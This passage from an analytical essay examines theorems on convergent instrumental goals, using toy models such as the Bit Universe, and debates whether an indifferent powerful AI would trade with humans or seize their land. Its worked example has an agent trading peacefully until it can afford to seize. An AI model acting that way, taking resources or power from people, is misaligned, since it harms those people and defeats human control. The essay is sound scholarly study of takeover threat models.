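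Next, take any strategy $\eta$ that has only null actions in region $i$. Change it so that the agent leaves idle whatever $\eta$ would have sent there. The null actions returned at most what they received, so the agent has at least as many resources as before, and the rest of $\eta$ is still feasible without region $i$. Its outcome in the other regions is therefore no better than $u$. Write $u_i$ for the constant utility that the agent assigns to region $i$. Then

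$$U(\beta) + u_i \;>\; u + u_i \;\geq\; U(\eta).$$

The combination beats $\eta$, so $\eta$ is not optimal.

Suppose the agent in the example wants the lamp lit. Without the key it can't flip the switch, so $u = 0$. Taking the key is a free lunch and lets the agent reach utility 1, so every optimal strategy takes the key from the hook.

The argument that $\eta$ can't beat $u$ depends on idle resources carrying over without loss. If idle food rots but region $i$ has a freezer that returns it unchanged, freezing the food is a null action that can still help the agent in other regions. A strategy with only null actions in region $i$ could then do better than $u$.

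Thorstad restates the theorem with a different condition, that the agent gains utility by adding a cheap lunch to an optimal plan for the other regions without changing that plan. This condition can never hold for an indifferent agent, because by Lemma 1 adding the lunch leaves its utility the same. In the original theorem, the agent gains by switching to a different plan for the other regions, one it couldn't have carried out without the new resources.

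The cheap lunch matters less to Theorem 2 than its prominence suggests. Let $v$ be the best outcome the agent can reach in the other regions when it may also use region $i$ in any way. The second half of the proof shows that if $v > u$, every optimal strategy has a non-null action in region $i$. The converse also holds if HALT is a null action there, because when $v = u$ the agent can reach the best possible outcome by choosing HALT in region $i$ throughout. So an indifferent agent must take something from the region exactly when the region can improve the best outcome elsewhere, and a suitable cheap lunch is one way to show that it can.

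This comparison treats regions one at a time. Suppose a spare key lies under a doormat in a third region. The agent can now light the lamp without going near the hook, so $u = 1$ for the hook and Theorem 2 no longer applies there. The theorem doesn't apply to the doormat either, because the agent could use the key on the hook. Yet every optimal strategy takes at least one of the keys. If a modeller merges the hook and the doormat into one region, the theorem applies again. Its conclusion about a place therefore depends on what is available elsewhere and on where the modeller draws the boundaries.

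### When the agent cares a little

Theorem 3 extends the result to an agent that does have preferences about region $i$. Let $\Delta u_i$ be the difference between the highest and lowest values of $U_i$, which is the most that the region's final state could matter to the agent. If the conditions of Theorem 2 hold and

$$U(\beta) > u + \Delta u_i,$$

then every optimal strategy has a non-null action in region $i$.

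The proof assumes the worst. Suppose that the lunch leaves region $i$ in the state the agent likes least, while a strategy $\eta$ with only null actions there leaves it in the state the agent likes most. The combined strategy still wins, since

$$U(\beta) + \min U_i \;>\; u + \Delta u_i + \min U_i \;=\; u + \max U_i \;\geq\; U(\eta).$$

Suppose, for example, that a lit lamp is worth 1 to the agent and a full hook is worth 0.3. The agent gains more by using the key than it could lose at the hook, so it takes the key. If a full hook is worth 2, the theorem doesn't apply, and an agent that can't put the key back will leave it on the hook.

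The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because taking resources may lower the agent's utility by much less than $\Delta u_i$. Suppose the agent *can* put the key back, and having the key on its hook is worth 100. Every optimal strategy then takes the key, lights the lamp and returns the key before the final step, even though lighting the lamp gains only 1, far below the threshold of 100.

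The proof relies on the agent valuing only the final state. If utility is instead summed over all time steps, as in Thorstad's restatement, the worst-case loss in region $i$ over the $k$ steps after the starting state rises to $k\,\Delta u_i$, and the same proof works only if the gain is larger than that.

### Solar panels are not a cheap lunch

Benson-Tilsen and Soares intend "cheap lunches" to represent actions that eventually return more resources than they use. Their example is solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make but later collect more than that.

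The formal definition excludes this example. Every action in a cheap lunch must return its whole share one step later, and a new solar panel takes much longer to return the energy used to make it. The *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, estimates that this takes approximately one year of a panel's roughly twenty-year lifespan. If each time step is a month, the agent needs about twelve steps to recover its energy, so the plan fails the definition at the first step.

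With time steps of two years, the agent could build the panel and recover the energy spent on it within a single step, so the same investment would count as a cheap lunch. The definition therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides time, even though that doesn't affect whether the panel is worth building.

The argument can be repaired by looking at when the rest of the strategy needs the borrowed resources. Suppose an agent starts with ten units of energy, and its plan for the other regions uses all ten at step 5. It spends them at step 0 on a solar panel in region $i$, and from step 1 onwards it collects three units per step, each batch arriving one step later:

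| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in the pool | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

The agent has twelve units by step 5, so the original plan still works. If that plan had needed the ten units at step 3, building the panel would have made the plan fail, because the agent would have had only six.

In general, let $Q^t$ be the pool the agent actually has when it makes the investment. Lemma 1 still holds if, at every step,

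$$P^t \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_{j \neq i} R_j^t \;\subseteq\; Q^t .$$

If the agent returns borrowed resources before another region needs them, the other regions get the same shares as before and end in the same states, so an agent indifferent to the region it took from loses no utility. The agent doesn't have to return resources that no other region ever needs. Because the model represents the pool as a set of named tokens, it must also let new units of energy count as replacements for those the agent spent.

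The same repair works for Theorem 2. Its proof uses the cheap lunch only to show that the combined strategy is feasible, so the proof works for any investment if the combined strategy is feasible and its outcome in the other regions is better than $u$. Suppose the agent wants to light a beacon that needs twelve units at step 5, and region $i$ is the only source of new energy. The agent can light the beacon only with the panel, because without it the agent never has more than ten units. Every optimal strategy therefore collects energy in region $i$, although the investment is not a cheap lunch.

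Benson-Tilsen and Soares were therefore right about the solar panel, but their definition was too narrow. The broader condition is harder to check because it depends on the timing of everything else the agent plans to do.

### From one agent to most agents

Benson-Tilsen and Soares interpret Theorem 3 as partly confirming Omohundro's thesis. They argue that if some real actions produce more resources than they consume, and those resources give agents more freedom to act, then most agents "will have a strong incentive to pursue these goals". They add that an agent will refrain from those actions only if its utility function strongly discourages them.

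The theorems don't show that most agents would take resources from a region they don't value, because each theorem concerns one agent with a given utility function. The corollary to Theorem 1 applies to every utility function that is indifferent to the region, but it guarantees only that taking resources is among the best options. Theorem 2 reaches the stronger conclusion, but its third condition depends on what the agent wants in the other regions. For example, an agent that wants the room dark has no use for the key. A claim about most agents needs a way of counting utility functions, which later models based on Markov decision processes were intended to provide.

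The theorems also don't show that the incentive is strong. Theorem 2 requires the better outcome to exceed $u$, but the difference can be arbitrarily small. If lighting the lamp is worth 0.01 and a full hook is worth 0.02, an agent that can't return the key will leave it on the hook, because even its weak preference for a full hook outweighs its reason for taking the key.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* warns that none of its mathematics is difficult, and the proofs need little more than set inclusion and a comparison of sums. Alexander Turner, who wrote *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* before he developed his own model of power, was surprised that anyone had formulated and proved instrumental convergence, even in a toy model, and he slightly raised his estimate of the existential risk from unfriendly AI. He later accepted a commenter's objection to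 the word "proven" and said he would change his wording.

Thorstad, by contrast, finds the results unsurprising. He writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning, and that an agent with no concern for a region might treat it the same way. Both reactions make sense. Someone who doubted that the argument could be stated precisely has a reason to update on the theorems. Someone who already accepted the reasoning but doubted that real agents would be indifferent, or that the resources would be easy to take, has much less reason to, because the theorems assume both.

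### What counts as taking

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use "seizing resources" to mean actions that increase the agent's pool. But the theorems show only that the agent takes a non-null action, which doesn't always increase the pool. The definition of a non-null action compares what a region returns with the share it received. If the agent sends ten units of fuel to a region and gets back one unit of ore, the action is non-null, although the agent has nine fewer resources. If a region returns a token that the agent already holds elsewhere, the action is also non-null, but the pool stays the same.

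Even HALT, the action of doing nothing, can be non-null, because the definitions allow a region to yield resources under it. For example, an orchard might drop apples into the agent's pool whatever the agent does. Every strategy then has a non-null action in the orchard, so the conclusion of Theorem 2 holds trivially, and we can't infer from it what the agent is trying to get.

A non-null action also doesn't have to damage the region. The model has separate functions for a region's next state and the resources it returns, and doesn't require any relationship between them. An agent could gain information by copying the books in a library, which leaves the library as it was, or gain heat by burning them. Both actions are non-null, and the theorems don't distinguish between them.

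How much the agent will take is also open. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that an agent with no preferences about a region "will strip that region of resources whenever doing so yields net resources". Theorem 2 supports this only when the resources make a better outcome possible elsewhere, and even then it guarantees only one non-null action. Suppose an agent wants only to finish a bridge, needs one more plank, and is indifferent to a forest. Every optimal strategy fells at least one tree. If felling trees uses up no resources, some optimal strategies fell only one and others clear the whole forest, because the agent has no use for more wood and no reason to leave the trees standing. Predicting how much it will take requires knowing what each further tree would let it achieve.

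## A universe of bits that can be burned for energy

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Energy has only one good use there, turning 0s into 1s, so we can work out exactly how much an agent takes from a region.

### The rules

Each region is a row of $m$ bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The values 0 and 1 stand for two ordered configurations of a small part of the region, and X stands for disorder. At each step, in each region, the agent may burn one bit, flip one bit, do both or do neither. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and turns the bit into X for good. Flipping turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0, and uses up one unit of energy that the agent has allocated to the region. The agent's utility is a weighted count of the 1s in the final state:

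$$U(\bar s) = \sum_i w_i \cdot (\text{number of 1s in region } i), \qquad w_i \geq 0.$$

The agent is indifferent to a region exactly when the region's weight is 0.

To write this in the terms of the Regional Allocation Model, let $e_{i,j}$ be the energy token that comes from bit $j$ of region $i$. If that bit is still a 0 or a 1, then

$$T_i^R(R_i, \text{burn } j, s_i) = R_i \cup \{e_{i,j}\}.$$

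A flip returns the region's share minus any one token. Because each bit can be burned only once, the agent never gains a token it already has, so no energy is wasted.

Burning a bit requires no resources. With an empty share, it returns $\{e_{i,j}\}$, so it preserves the share and adds something new. Burning one bit and then halting is therefore a free lunch, and one exists in every region with an unburned bit. By the corollary to Theorem 1, an agent indifferent to such a region has at least one optimal strategy that takes something from it.

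Physicists have studied a similar exchange of order for energy. *Work and information processing in a solvable model of Maxwell's demon* (Mandal and Jarzynski, 2012) describes a device that uses heat from its surroundings to lift a weight while a stream of bits passes by. If all the incoming bits are 0, the device can lift any weight, but it scrambles the bits as it does so. It can't lift anything if they are an even mixture of 0s and 1s. The Bit Universe is much cruder, since every 0 or 1 yields a full unit of energy whatever its neighbours are. It also has no way to turn an X back into an ordered bit, whereas Mandal and Jarzynski's device can run in reverse and use a falling weight to restore order.

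### Two regions worked by hand

Suppose there are two regions with two bits each. Region $h$ starts as (1,0) and region $g$ as (0,0). The weight of $g$ is 1, the weight of $h$ is $w$, and the agent starts with no energy.

Take $w = 0$ first. If the agent leaves $h$ alone, its only fuel is in $g$. It can burn one bit of $g$ and use the energy to flip the other, which gives utility 1. It does better by burning $h$:

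| Step | $h$ at the start | $g$ at the start | Pool | In $h$ | In $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,0) | (0,0) | empty | burn the first bit | HALT |
| 1 | (X,0) | (0,0) | $e_{h,1}$ | burn the second bit | flip the first bit |
| 2 | (X,X) | (1,0) | $e_{h,2}$ | HALT | flip the second bit |
| 3 | (X,X) | (1,1) | empty | HALT | HALT |

The final utility is 2, the most that $g$ can provide. Reaching it takes two flips and requires leaving every bit of $g$ unburned, so every optimal strategy gets the two units of energy it needs by burning both bits of $h$.

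For other values of $w$, it helps to ask how many 1s the final state can contain. Suppose the agent burns $b$ of the four bits. At most $4 - b$ bits can then be 1. The universe starts with a single 1, and the agent can afford at most $b$ flips, so there can also be at most $1 + b$ of them. No value of $b$ allows more than two 1s. The agent can place them in three ways:

| Where the two 1s end up | How the agent gets there | Utility |
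|---|---|---|
| both in $g$ | burn both bits of $h$, flip both bits of $g$ | $2$ |
| one in each region | burn one bit of $g$, flip the other | $1 + w$ |
| both in $h$ | burn one bit of $g$, flip the 0 in $h$ | $2w$ |

The best attainable utility is the largest of $2$, $1 + w$ and $2w$. Since $1 + w$ is the average of the other two, it is never larger than both. When $w$ is below 1, the agent strips $h$ completely, even though it places some value on the 1 there. When $w$ is above 1, it burns part of $g$ to improve $h$. Leaving $h$ unchanged gives at most $1 + w$, so doing so is optimal only when $w = 1$ and all three options tie.

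Which bits the agent burns depends on their current values as well as the region weights. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example with one bit in each of three regions: $x = 1$ in region $a$, $y = 0$ in region $b$ and $z = 0$ in region $c$, with $w_a < w_c < w_b$. If only $x$ and $y$ exist, the agent burns $x$ to set $y$ to 1, which raises its utility from $w_a$ to $w_b$. If $z$ also exists, the agent burns $z$ instead, although region $c$ has a higher weight than region $a$. Because $z$ is 0, it contributes nothing to utility, so burning it lets the agent keep $x$ and finish with $w_a + w_b$.

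### Why Theorem 3 stops at one half

Theorem 3 says that the agent must take resources from a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it. Here, the best outcome in $g$ without energy from $h$ is $u = 1$, and with that energy it is 2. The utility of $h$ ranges from 0 for (X,X) to $2w$ for (1,1), so $\Delta u_h = 2w$. The theorem's condition is therefore

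$$2 > 1 + 2w,$$

which holds only when $w < 0.5$. But the agent in fact strips $h$ whenever $w < 1$.

The gap arises because the theorem compares stripping $h$ with an outcome the agent can't reach, in which it takes nothing from $h$ but still gets one 1 in $g$ and finishes with $h$ at (1,1), for a total of $1 + 2w$. If the agent takes nothing from $h$, burning one bit of $g$ gives it one unit of energy, which can flip the other bit of $g$ or the 0 in $h$, but not both. The best alternatives it can reach are therefore worth $1 + w$ and $2w$, both below 2 as long as $w < 1$.

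The gap disappears if $h$ starts as (1,1). The agent can then get a total of $1 + 2w$ by leaving $h$ alone and getting one 1 in $g$. Stripping $h$ still gives 2, and the agent does so exactly when $w < 0.5$, as the theorem's condition suggests. When $w$ is above 0.5, every optimal strategy leaves $h$ untouched. So Benson-Tilsen and Soares's claim that this agent doesn't leave $h$ alone whatever its values are can fail when a region is already in the state the agent likes best.

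### The general results

Theorem 2 guarantees only one non-null action in a region to which the agent is indifferent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a much stronger result for the Bit Universe. If the agent is indifferent to $h$ and gives every other region a positive weight, and at least $m$ bits outside $h$ start at 0, then every optimal strategy burns all of the bits in $h$, or all but one.

The proof shows that if a supposedly optimal strategy left two unburned bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in $h$, the agent could have done better.

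- If some bit outside $h$ is still 0 at the end, the agent can burn $x_1$ and use the energy to set that bit to 1. This raises its utility, so the strategy wasn't optimal.
- If every bit outside $h$ is 1 or X, the agent must have burned some bit $y$ outside $h$. Otherwise, it would have turned at least $m$ 0s into 1s using the energy from at most $m - 2$ bits of $h$. The agent can burn $x_1$ instead of $y$ and carry on as before. If $y$ was a 1, keeping it already raises utility. If it was a 0, the agent can burn $x_2$ and use that energy to set $y$ to 1. Either way, the original strategy wasn't optimal.

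The second case assumes that the agent starts with almost no energy, which the paper doesn't state. The counting works with one starting unit but can fail with two. In the worked case with $w = 0$, for example, two units would let the agent flip both bits of $g$ immediately without touching $h$. The proof also lengthens the original strategy, so it assumes that the agent has no deadline. If the worked case allowed only two steps before the final HALT, the agent could flip at most one bit of $g$, and it could get the energy for that from $g$ itself.

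The exception for one remaining bit is necessary. Suppose $m = 2$, the agent is indifferent to $h$, and two other regions of equal weight start as (0,0) and (0,1). The agent can burn both bits of $h$ and flip two of the three 0s, or it can burn one bit of $h$ and one of the 0s elsewhere, then flip the other two 0s. Either way, it finishes with three 1s. When each region contains only one bit, the result guarantees nothing, because all but one of a region's bits is then zero bits.

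Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the result covers almost any starting configuration, but whether it does depends on the number of regions. Suppose every bit starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability. With only two regions, all $m$ bits outside $h$ must be 0, which has probability $2^{-m}$. With four regions of 100 bits each, an average of 150 of the 300 bits outside $h$ are 0, and fewer than 100 would be extremely unlikely.

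A second result is that if an agent cares about $h$ at all, every optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 in $h$. If two were left, the agent could burn one and use the energy to flip the other, gaining $w_h$. This proof uses only bits inside $h$, so it doesn't depend on the other regions or on the agent's starting energy, though it again requires enough time. The result doesn't imply that the agent takes energy from $h$ for use elsewhere, since it is consistent with $h$ ending up full of 1s or full of Xs.

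### Changing one rule at a time

Suppose that reaching a bit of $h$ to burn it now takes one unit of energy. In the worked case with $w = 0$, the agent must burn a bit of $g$ to get its first unit. If it uses that unit to burn a bit of $h$, it gets one unit back, for no net gain. Its best attainable utility is 1 whether or not it touches $h$, so some optimal strategies leave $h$ alone. Others burn a bit of $h$ along the way, because doing so neither helps nor harms an indifferent agent. If reaching each bit of $h$ takes two units, the agent would have to burn both bits of $g$ before it could burn anything in $h$. It would then have nothing left in $g$ to flip, so every optimal strategy leaves $h$ alone.

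This agrees with MIRI's summary that agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to if those resources are more useful than the ones spent extracting them. But it also matters whether the agent spends energy once or for each bit. Suppose the agent starts with one unit of energy and must spend one unit before it can burn any number of bits in $h$. It can then burn both bits and flip both bits of $g$, for a utility of 2, whereas leaving $h$ alone gives only 1. If it had to spend one unit for each bit, it would gain nothing from $h$. A one-time energy requirement therefore protects a small region better than a large one.

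A cost of one unit per bit also changes the effect of a small preference. Under the original rules, the agent burns the 1 in $h$ whenever $w$ is below 1. With the cost, any positive weight protects that 1, because the agent would lose $w$ and gain no energy by burning it. The 0 in $h$ is not protected while $w$ is below 1, because the agent loses nothing overall by burning it.

Under the original rules, if $g$ starts as (1,1) and $w = 0$, the agent already has the best possible utility of 2. It can leave $h$ alone, or burn both bits of $h$ and leave the energy unused. More generally, if $z$ bits outside $h$ start at 0, with $z \leq m$, the agent does best by turning all of them into 1s without burning any bit outside $h$. Every optimal strategy therefore burns at least $z$ bits of $h$, and some burn exactly $z$.

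Free storage, by contrast, matters very little in this universe. In the worked case, the agent spends each token one step after burning the bit it came from, so the strategy would still work if unspent tokens vanished after a step. Energy stays in the unburned bits until the agent needs it. To stop the agent saving energy, a modeller would have to make the bits decay.

Thorstad restates the Bit Universe with a different fuel rule, under which the agent can burn only 1s and can turn 0s into 1s but not back. The number of 1s plus the units of energy in the pool then never rises, so the agent can only move 1s from one region to another. In the worked case with $w = 0$, if utility still depends only on the final state, the agent does best by burning the 1 in $h$ and creating one in $g$, for a utility of 1. It still takes from $h$, but the 0 there is now safe because it can't be burned. The result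 that an agent leaves at most one 0 in a region it cares about also fails under this rule, since a universe that starts with only 0s and no energy has nothing to burn.

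## An inhabited region: trade, seizure or being left alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked what a powerful agent would do in an inhabited region to which it is indifferent. By Theorem 2, the agent takes a non-null action there whenever doing so makes a better outcome possible elsewhere. But trade also brings in resources, so an agent that buys grain from the inhabitants satisfies the theorem, as does one that drives them off their land.

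### Reasons to expect peace

In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the mathematical physicist Tipler (2015) argues that people and AI systems would have nothing to fight over, because people can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AI systems could live in space and expand into the whole universe. He expects AI systems to leave the Earth for good, much as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley.

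Hall relies on trade instead in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of a 2007 book on machine ethics. By the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from exchange even if one is better at making everything. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make one of either. In an eight-hour day you make 64 widgets, Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you swap twelve widgets for all of his doohickeys. You finish with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours alone. Joe finishes with twelve widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours. Hall concludes that AI systems would gain by trading with us even if they became much more productive than we are.

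In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser (2014) restates a reply he first made to Omohundro in 2008. Omohundro had warned that AI systems without explicit goals to the contrary would act like human sociopaths in pursuing resources. Waser answers that any agent with enough foresight would see that ignoring other people's interests works only briefly, before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches".

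This argument depends on the villagers being a threat. Goertzel (2008), in *Ethics as an Attractor*, doubts that the argument holds when some members of a society are vastly more capable than others. He would then expect members of each group to treat each other ethically, and the stronger group to exploit the weaker. In a comment on the post, Waser offered slavery as a counterexample, saying it ended because cooperation was more profitable, not because slaves revolted. Goertzel replied that enslaved people had never been much less capable than their owners, so slavery doesn't test the case he had in mind.

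Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman raised a similar objection in 2010, asking what would happen if an AI were too powerful for humans to threaten. Waser responds that many diverse agents do better than a single immense one, so sociability will eventually win whether or not anyone can threaten the AI. But he concedes that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem.

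On his website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro suggested that weaker parties could resist a stronger competitor by making themselves so complex that it would waste resources on understanding and fighting them. Posing hard problems appears to be easier than solving them, so even a weak party might have enough resources for this defence.

### The net yield of the human region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Tipler that an agent can use both the asteroids and the Earth. To show that it would leave people alone, one has to show that the resources in their region aren't worth the effort of taking them. They find this implausible, because each square metre of land receives on the order of $10^7$ joules of sunlight per day and holds on the order of $10^8$ joules of chemical energy in biomass.

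By these figures, ten days of sunlight carry as much energy as everything that grows on the land. An agent that wanted energy would therefore gain far more in a year from covering the land with solar panels than from a single harvest. People might recover from a harvest, but they couldn't grow food under the panels.

The figures give the gross yield, but the argument depends on the net yield. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't estimate the resources needed to take the land. They infer that few would be needed from how readily humans have gained a surplus from the biosphere. But people, unlike forests and fields, might organise a defence.

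Abundance elsewhere also matters more than their reply to Tipler suggests. If an indifferent agent wants to build one bridge and the asteroids contain enough metal, it doesn't need the Earth. If it wants as much energy as possible, it would want even the sunlight that the Earth intercepts, which is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. It could collect that light without neglecting richer places, because in this model an agent acts in every region at once. An agent that could work in only one place at a time might take very long to reach the Earth.

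Benson-Tilsen and Soares disagree with Hall and Waser, arguing that the agent will trade only as long as it gains more by trading than it would by force. They consider Waser's view reasonable for a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But a machine with what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage" might gain far more by rearranging the human region, for example by replacing the biosphere with robotic laboratories, and nobody could stop it.

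Hall's example compares trade with each person working alone and leaves out theft. If you made the eight doohickeys yourself, you would have time left for 48 widgets, so trading with Joe is worth four widgets a day to you. If you could seize his workshop and get a net five widgets a day from it, you would gain more than by trading. You would also stop trading if arranging each day's exchange took you more than half an hour.

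Hall accepts much of this himself. He writes that two agents with different goals would each rather use a given resource than let the other have it, and that large disparities in ability could remove the evolutionary pressure towards cooperation. He also cites a 2006 World Bank survey, in which natural resources make up only 2 percent of the wealth of high-income countries. About 80 percent is intangible, such as skills and institutions, and can't be stolen. This gives an agent a good reason to leave people in place, but only if it has a use for their skills. An agent that can do everything itself with fewer resources may value the land more than the people on it.

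### Trading until the agent can afford to seize

Suppose the people in region $h$ will trade with the agent at most five times. Each trade takes one step and brings the agent one token. The agent can also seize the region, which uses up six tokens, returns eight one step later, and ends trade. The agent starts with two tokens and is indifferent to $h$. Each token can light one lamp in another region, which is worth one unit of utility. The agent has as much time as it needs.

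The agent can't seize the region at first, because it has only two tokens. After four trades it has six, and seizure becomes feasible:

| Plan | Tokens to spend on lamps |
|---|---|
| leave the region alone | 2 |
| trade five times | 7 |
| trade four times, then seize | 8 |
| trade five times, then seize | 9 |

The agent's best plan is to trade for as long as people are willing and then seize their resources. For the first five steps, it behaves exactly like an agent that only intends to trade. It could not carry out the seizure without the resources it gains from those trades.

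Theorem 2 implies that every optimal strategy has a non-null action in $h$, since the agent can light only two lamps without resources from $h$. But five peaceful trades are enough to satisfy this conclusion. Predicting the seizure requires comparing nine with seven, which the theorem doesn't do.

If seizure uses up $c$ tokens, it is feasible only if $c \leq 7$, because the agent has seven tokens after five trades. Seizure then leaves the agent with $7 - c + 8 = 15 - c$ tokens.

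| Tokens used up by seizure | Trade, then seize | Trade alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 7 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 8 | not feasible | 7 |

The agent's best strategy is to trade and never seize if seizure uses up eight or more tokens. If it started with one more token, it could carry out an eight-token seizure, but it would gain nothing by doing so, and it would lose if seizure used up more than eight. When seizure uses up only two tokens, the agent could seize immediately, but with no deadline it still trades first.

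An agent can also have too few tokens to carry out a profitable seizure. If it starts with none and seizure uses up six, five trades don't give it enough. The people could protect themselves from the original agent in the same way by stopping after three trades, when it has five tokens. The model can represent this rule because the region's state can include the number of trades so far.

If people were willing to trade forever, the agent would have more to lose by robbing them. Seizure gains it two tokens, but costs it one token for every later step at which it could have traded. An agent that values only the final state would therefore wait until the last opportunity, when seizing gains two tokens and trading gains one, and then seize. Suppose instead that the world never ends, and that the agent values a token at the next step $\delta$ times as much as a token now, with $0 < \delta < 1$.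 Trading forever is then worth

$$1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\delta},$$

which exceeds 2 when $\delta > \tfrac{1}{2}$. A patient enough agent never seizes the region.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses similar reasoning to argue that a powerful AI with no concern for people might still treat them tolerably. Thompson starts with a game in which an AI needs zinc that people own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, less well if it trades, and worst if it steals and is punished. It will therefore trade if people would be better off punishing a theft than leaving it unpunished.

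Thompson then considers people in a weaker position. If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival's territory, it has a reason to limit what it takes. If they can't move either, a patient AI still takes only part of their output, because taking more would leave it less to take later. If the AI has no long-term stake in them, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive until it pays in advance, since it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. In Thompson's view, the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI and people who can neither punish it nor leave.

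Apart from punishment, these protections all depend on the AI wanting what people produce. They are weak if the AI could get much more by replacing people with machines, so the land's net yield still matters.

### People who can see what the agent owns

In the Regional Allocation Model, the inhabitants of a region can respond to trades, gifts and attacks, but not to the agent's idle resources, such as an army camped just across the border.

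Suppose instead that people inspect the agent's whole pool before each trade and refuse if one more token would give it enough to seize the region. Seizure again uses up six tokens. An agent that starts with two tokens trades three times and reaches five, and then people refuse to trade. It never seizes the region, and it lights five lamps.

If this agent has a cannon, it needs only three tokens to seize the region. It still has two, so it can't seize the region yet, but one trade would enable it to. The people therefore refuse to trade at all. The agent never fires the cannon, but it lights only two lamps, three fewer than it would without one.

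The proof that a larger pool can't make an agent worse off assumes that idle resources don't affect the regions. It fails here because these people react to the cannon. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's claim that resources are never detrimental therefore depends on nobody reacting to them. Extra tokens, unlike the cannon, do no harm under this rule. An agent that starts with three, four or five tokens also finishes with five, and one that starts with six can seize the region immediately and finish with eight.

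A modeller could record the cannon in the state of region $h$, so that the people there could react to it. But then we would be comparing agents in two different starting states, which the result about larger pools doesn't cover.

The agent with the cannon would do best to sink it where the people can see. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options, because the other side responds to what the bargainer is able to do. The Regional Allocation Model rules out any gain from giving up an option.

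People can also commit themselves, and Hall describes the thirst for revenge as a commitment of this kind. Hunting down an offender often harms the victim more than it helps, but a marauder who knows that his victims will do it anyway has a reason to leave them alone. If the people in region $h$ would burn everything they own before surrendering it, seizure would return nothing, and the agent would do best to trade five times and stop. The model can represent this threat because it changes only what seizure returns.

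So far, the price of seizure has been fixed. In the contest models of conflict economics, each side chooses how much to spend on fighting, so the price depends on both. Suppose the agent has $R_a$ units of resources and the people have $R_h$. They spend $g_a$ and $g_h$ units on weapons and use the rest to produce output, one unit for each unit of resources. They then fight over the total output, and each side gets a share in proportion to its weapons. The agent's payoff is

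$$\frac{g_a}{g_a + g_h}\,\big(R_a + R_h - g_a - g_h\big).$$

If the agent has twelve units and the people have four, each side's best response to the other is to spend four on weapons. The remaining eight units of output are split equally, so both finish with four, even though the agent started with three times as much as the people. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this tendency for the poorer side to catch up the "paradox of power". The two sides' combined output would be higher without weapons, but disarmament isn't stable, because if only one side armed, it could take everything.

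The poorer side does this well only if its weapons are about as good. Suppose each side has twenty units, but one unit of the agent's weapons is as effective as 81 units of the people's. The agent then spends two units on weapons and the people spend eighteen. Of the twenty units of output that remain, the agent gets eighteen and the people get two. This supports Goertzel's doubts about very unequal societies. But the agent still finishes with less than the twenty units it would have had if neither side had armed. Fighting could still be worthwhile over a longer period if victory permanently removed the people as rivals.

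### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the Regional Allocation Model doesn't support the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He raises five objections. Some answers can be found in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's paper, written eight years earlier, and in later work.

Thorstad objects that the model replaces a question about goals with one about trade-offs. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that the agent is likely to have an option that takes enough from the human region to disempower humanity, and that it would prefer this option. Philosophers have long discussed when it is right to move resources between people, nations or generations, and he doesn't think the model adds much to those discussions. One answer is that an agent in this model pursues resources by accepting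 trade-offs. The trading agent above wants the region's tokens because it prefers nine lamps to seven. But Thorstad is right about the scale of the problem, since the general theorems guarantee only one non-null action, and the stronger result for the Bit Universe depends on there being enough 0s elsewhere.

Thorstad also sees a "wise fool" in the model, an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple-minded to consider the reasons against doing so. This describes the agent in the Bit Universe, which only counts 1s. But the theorems allow any utility function over a region's states, however subtle, and don't restrict how the agent reasons. Better reasoning helps the agent find better plans, but the utility function it uses to rank them stays fixed.

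A related objection is to the assumption that the agent is amoral. Thorstad points out that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, so we can't assume that a superintelligent one wouldn't understand why disempowering humanity is wrong. The theorems don't depend on that assumption, because an indifferent agent may know what people would think of a seizure and carry it out anyway. Waser, who is more optimistic about cooperation, also separates reasoning from motivation. He thinks that people's moral sense restrains them more than their rationality does, and he wants to give AI systems moral emotions that they can't modify. But we still need a reason to expect indifference, which the theorems don't provide. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they haven't shown that powerful AI systems are necessarily dangerous.

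Thorstad adds that designers would choose the region weights and would probably give the human region a large one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply in effect that the agent would then fill the region with 1s, which may not be what its inhabitants want. A large weight does protect people if a 1 stands for something they value, so designers would need to specify the right thing. Thompson gives two reasons they might fail. They may choose the wrong goal, or they may choose the right one but the system may learn a different goal that happened to produce good behaviour in training. These concerns are serious, but they don't come from the theorems.

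Finally, Thorstad argues that designers could prevent harmful trade-offs with fairly simple fixes. Several of his suggestions would change little within this model:

- **Bounded utility.** All the sets are finite, so every utility function in the model already has an upper bound. This protects people only if the agent can reach the bound without using their region.
- **Risk aversion.** Nothing happens by chance, so there are no risks to avoid.
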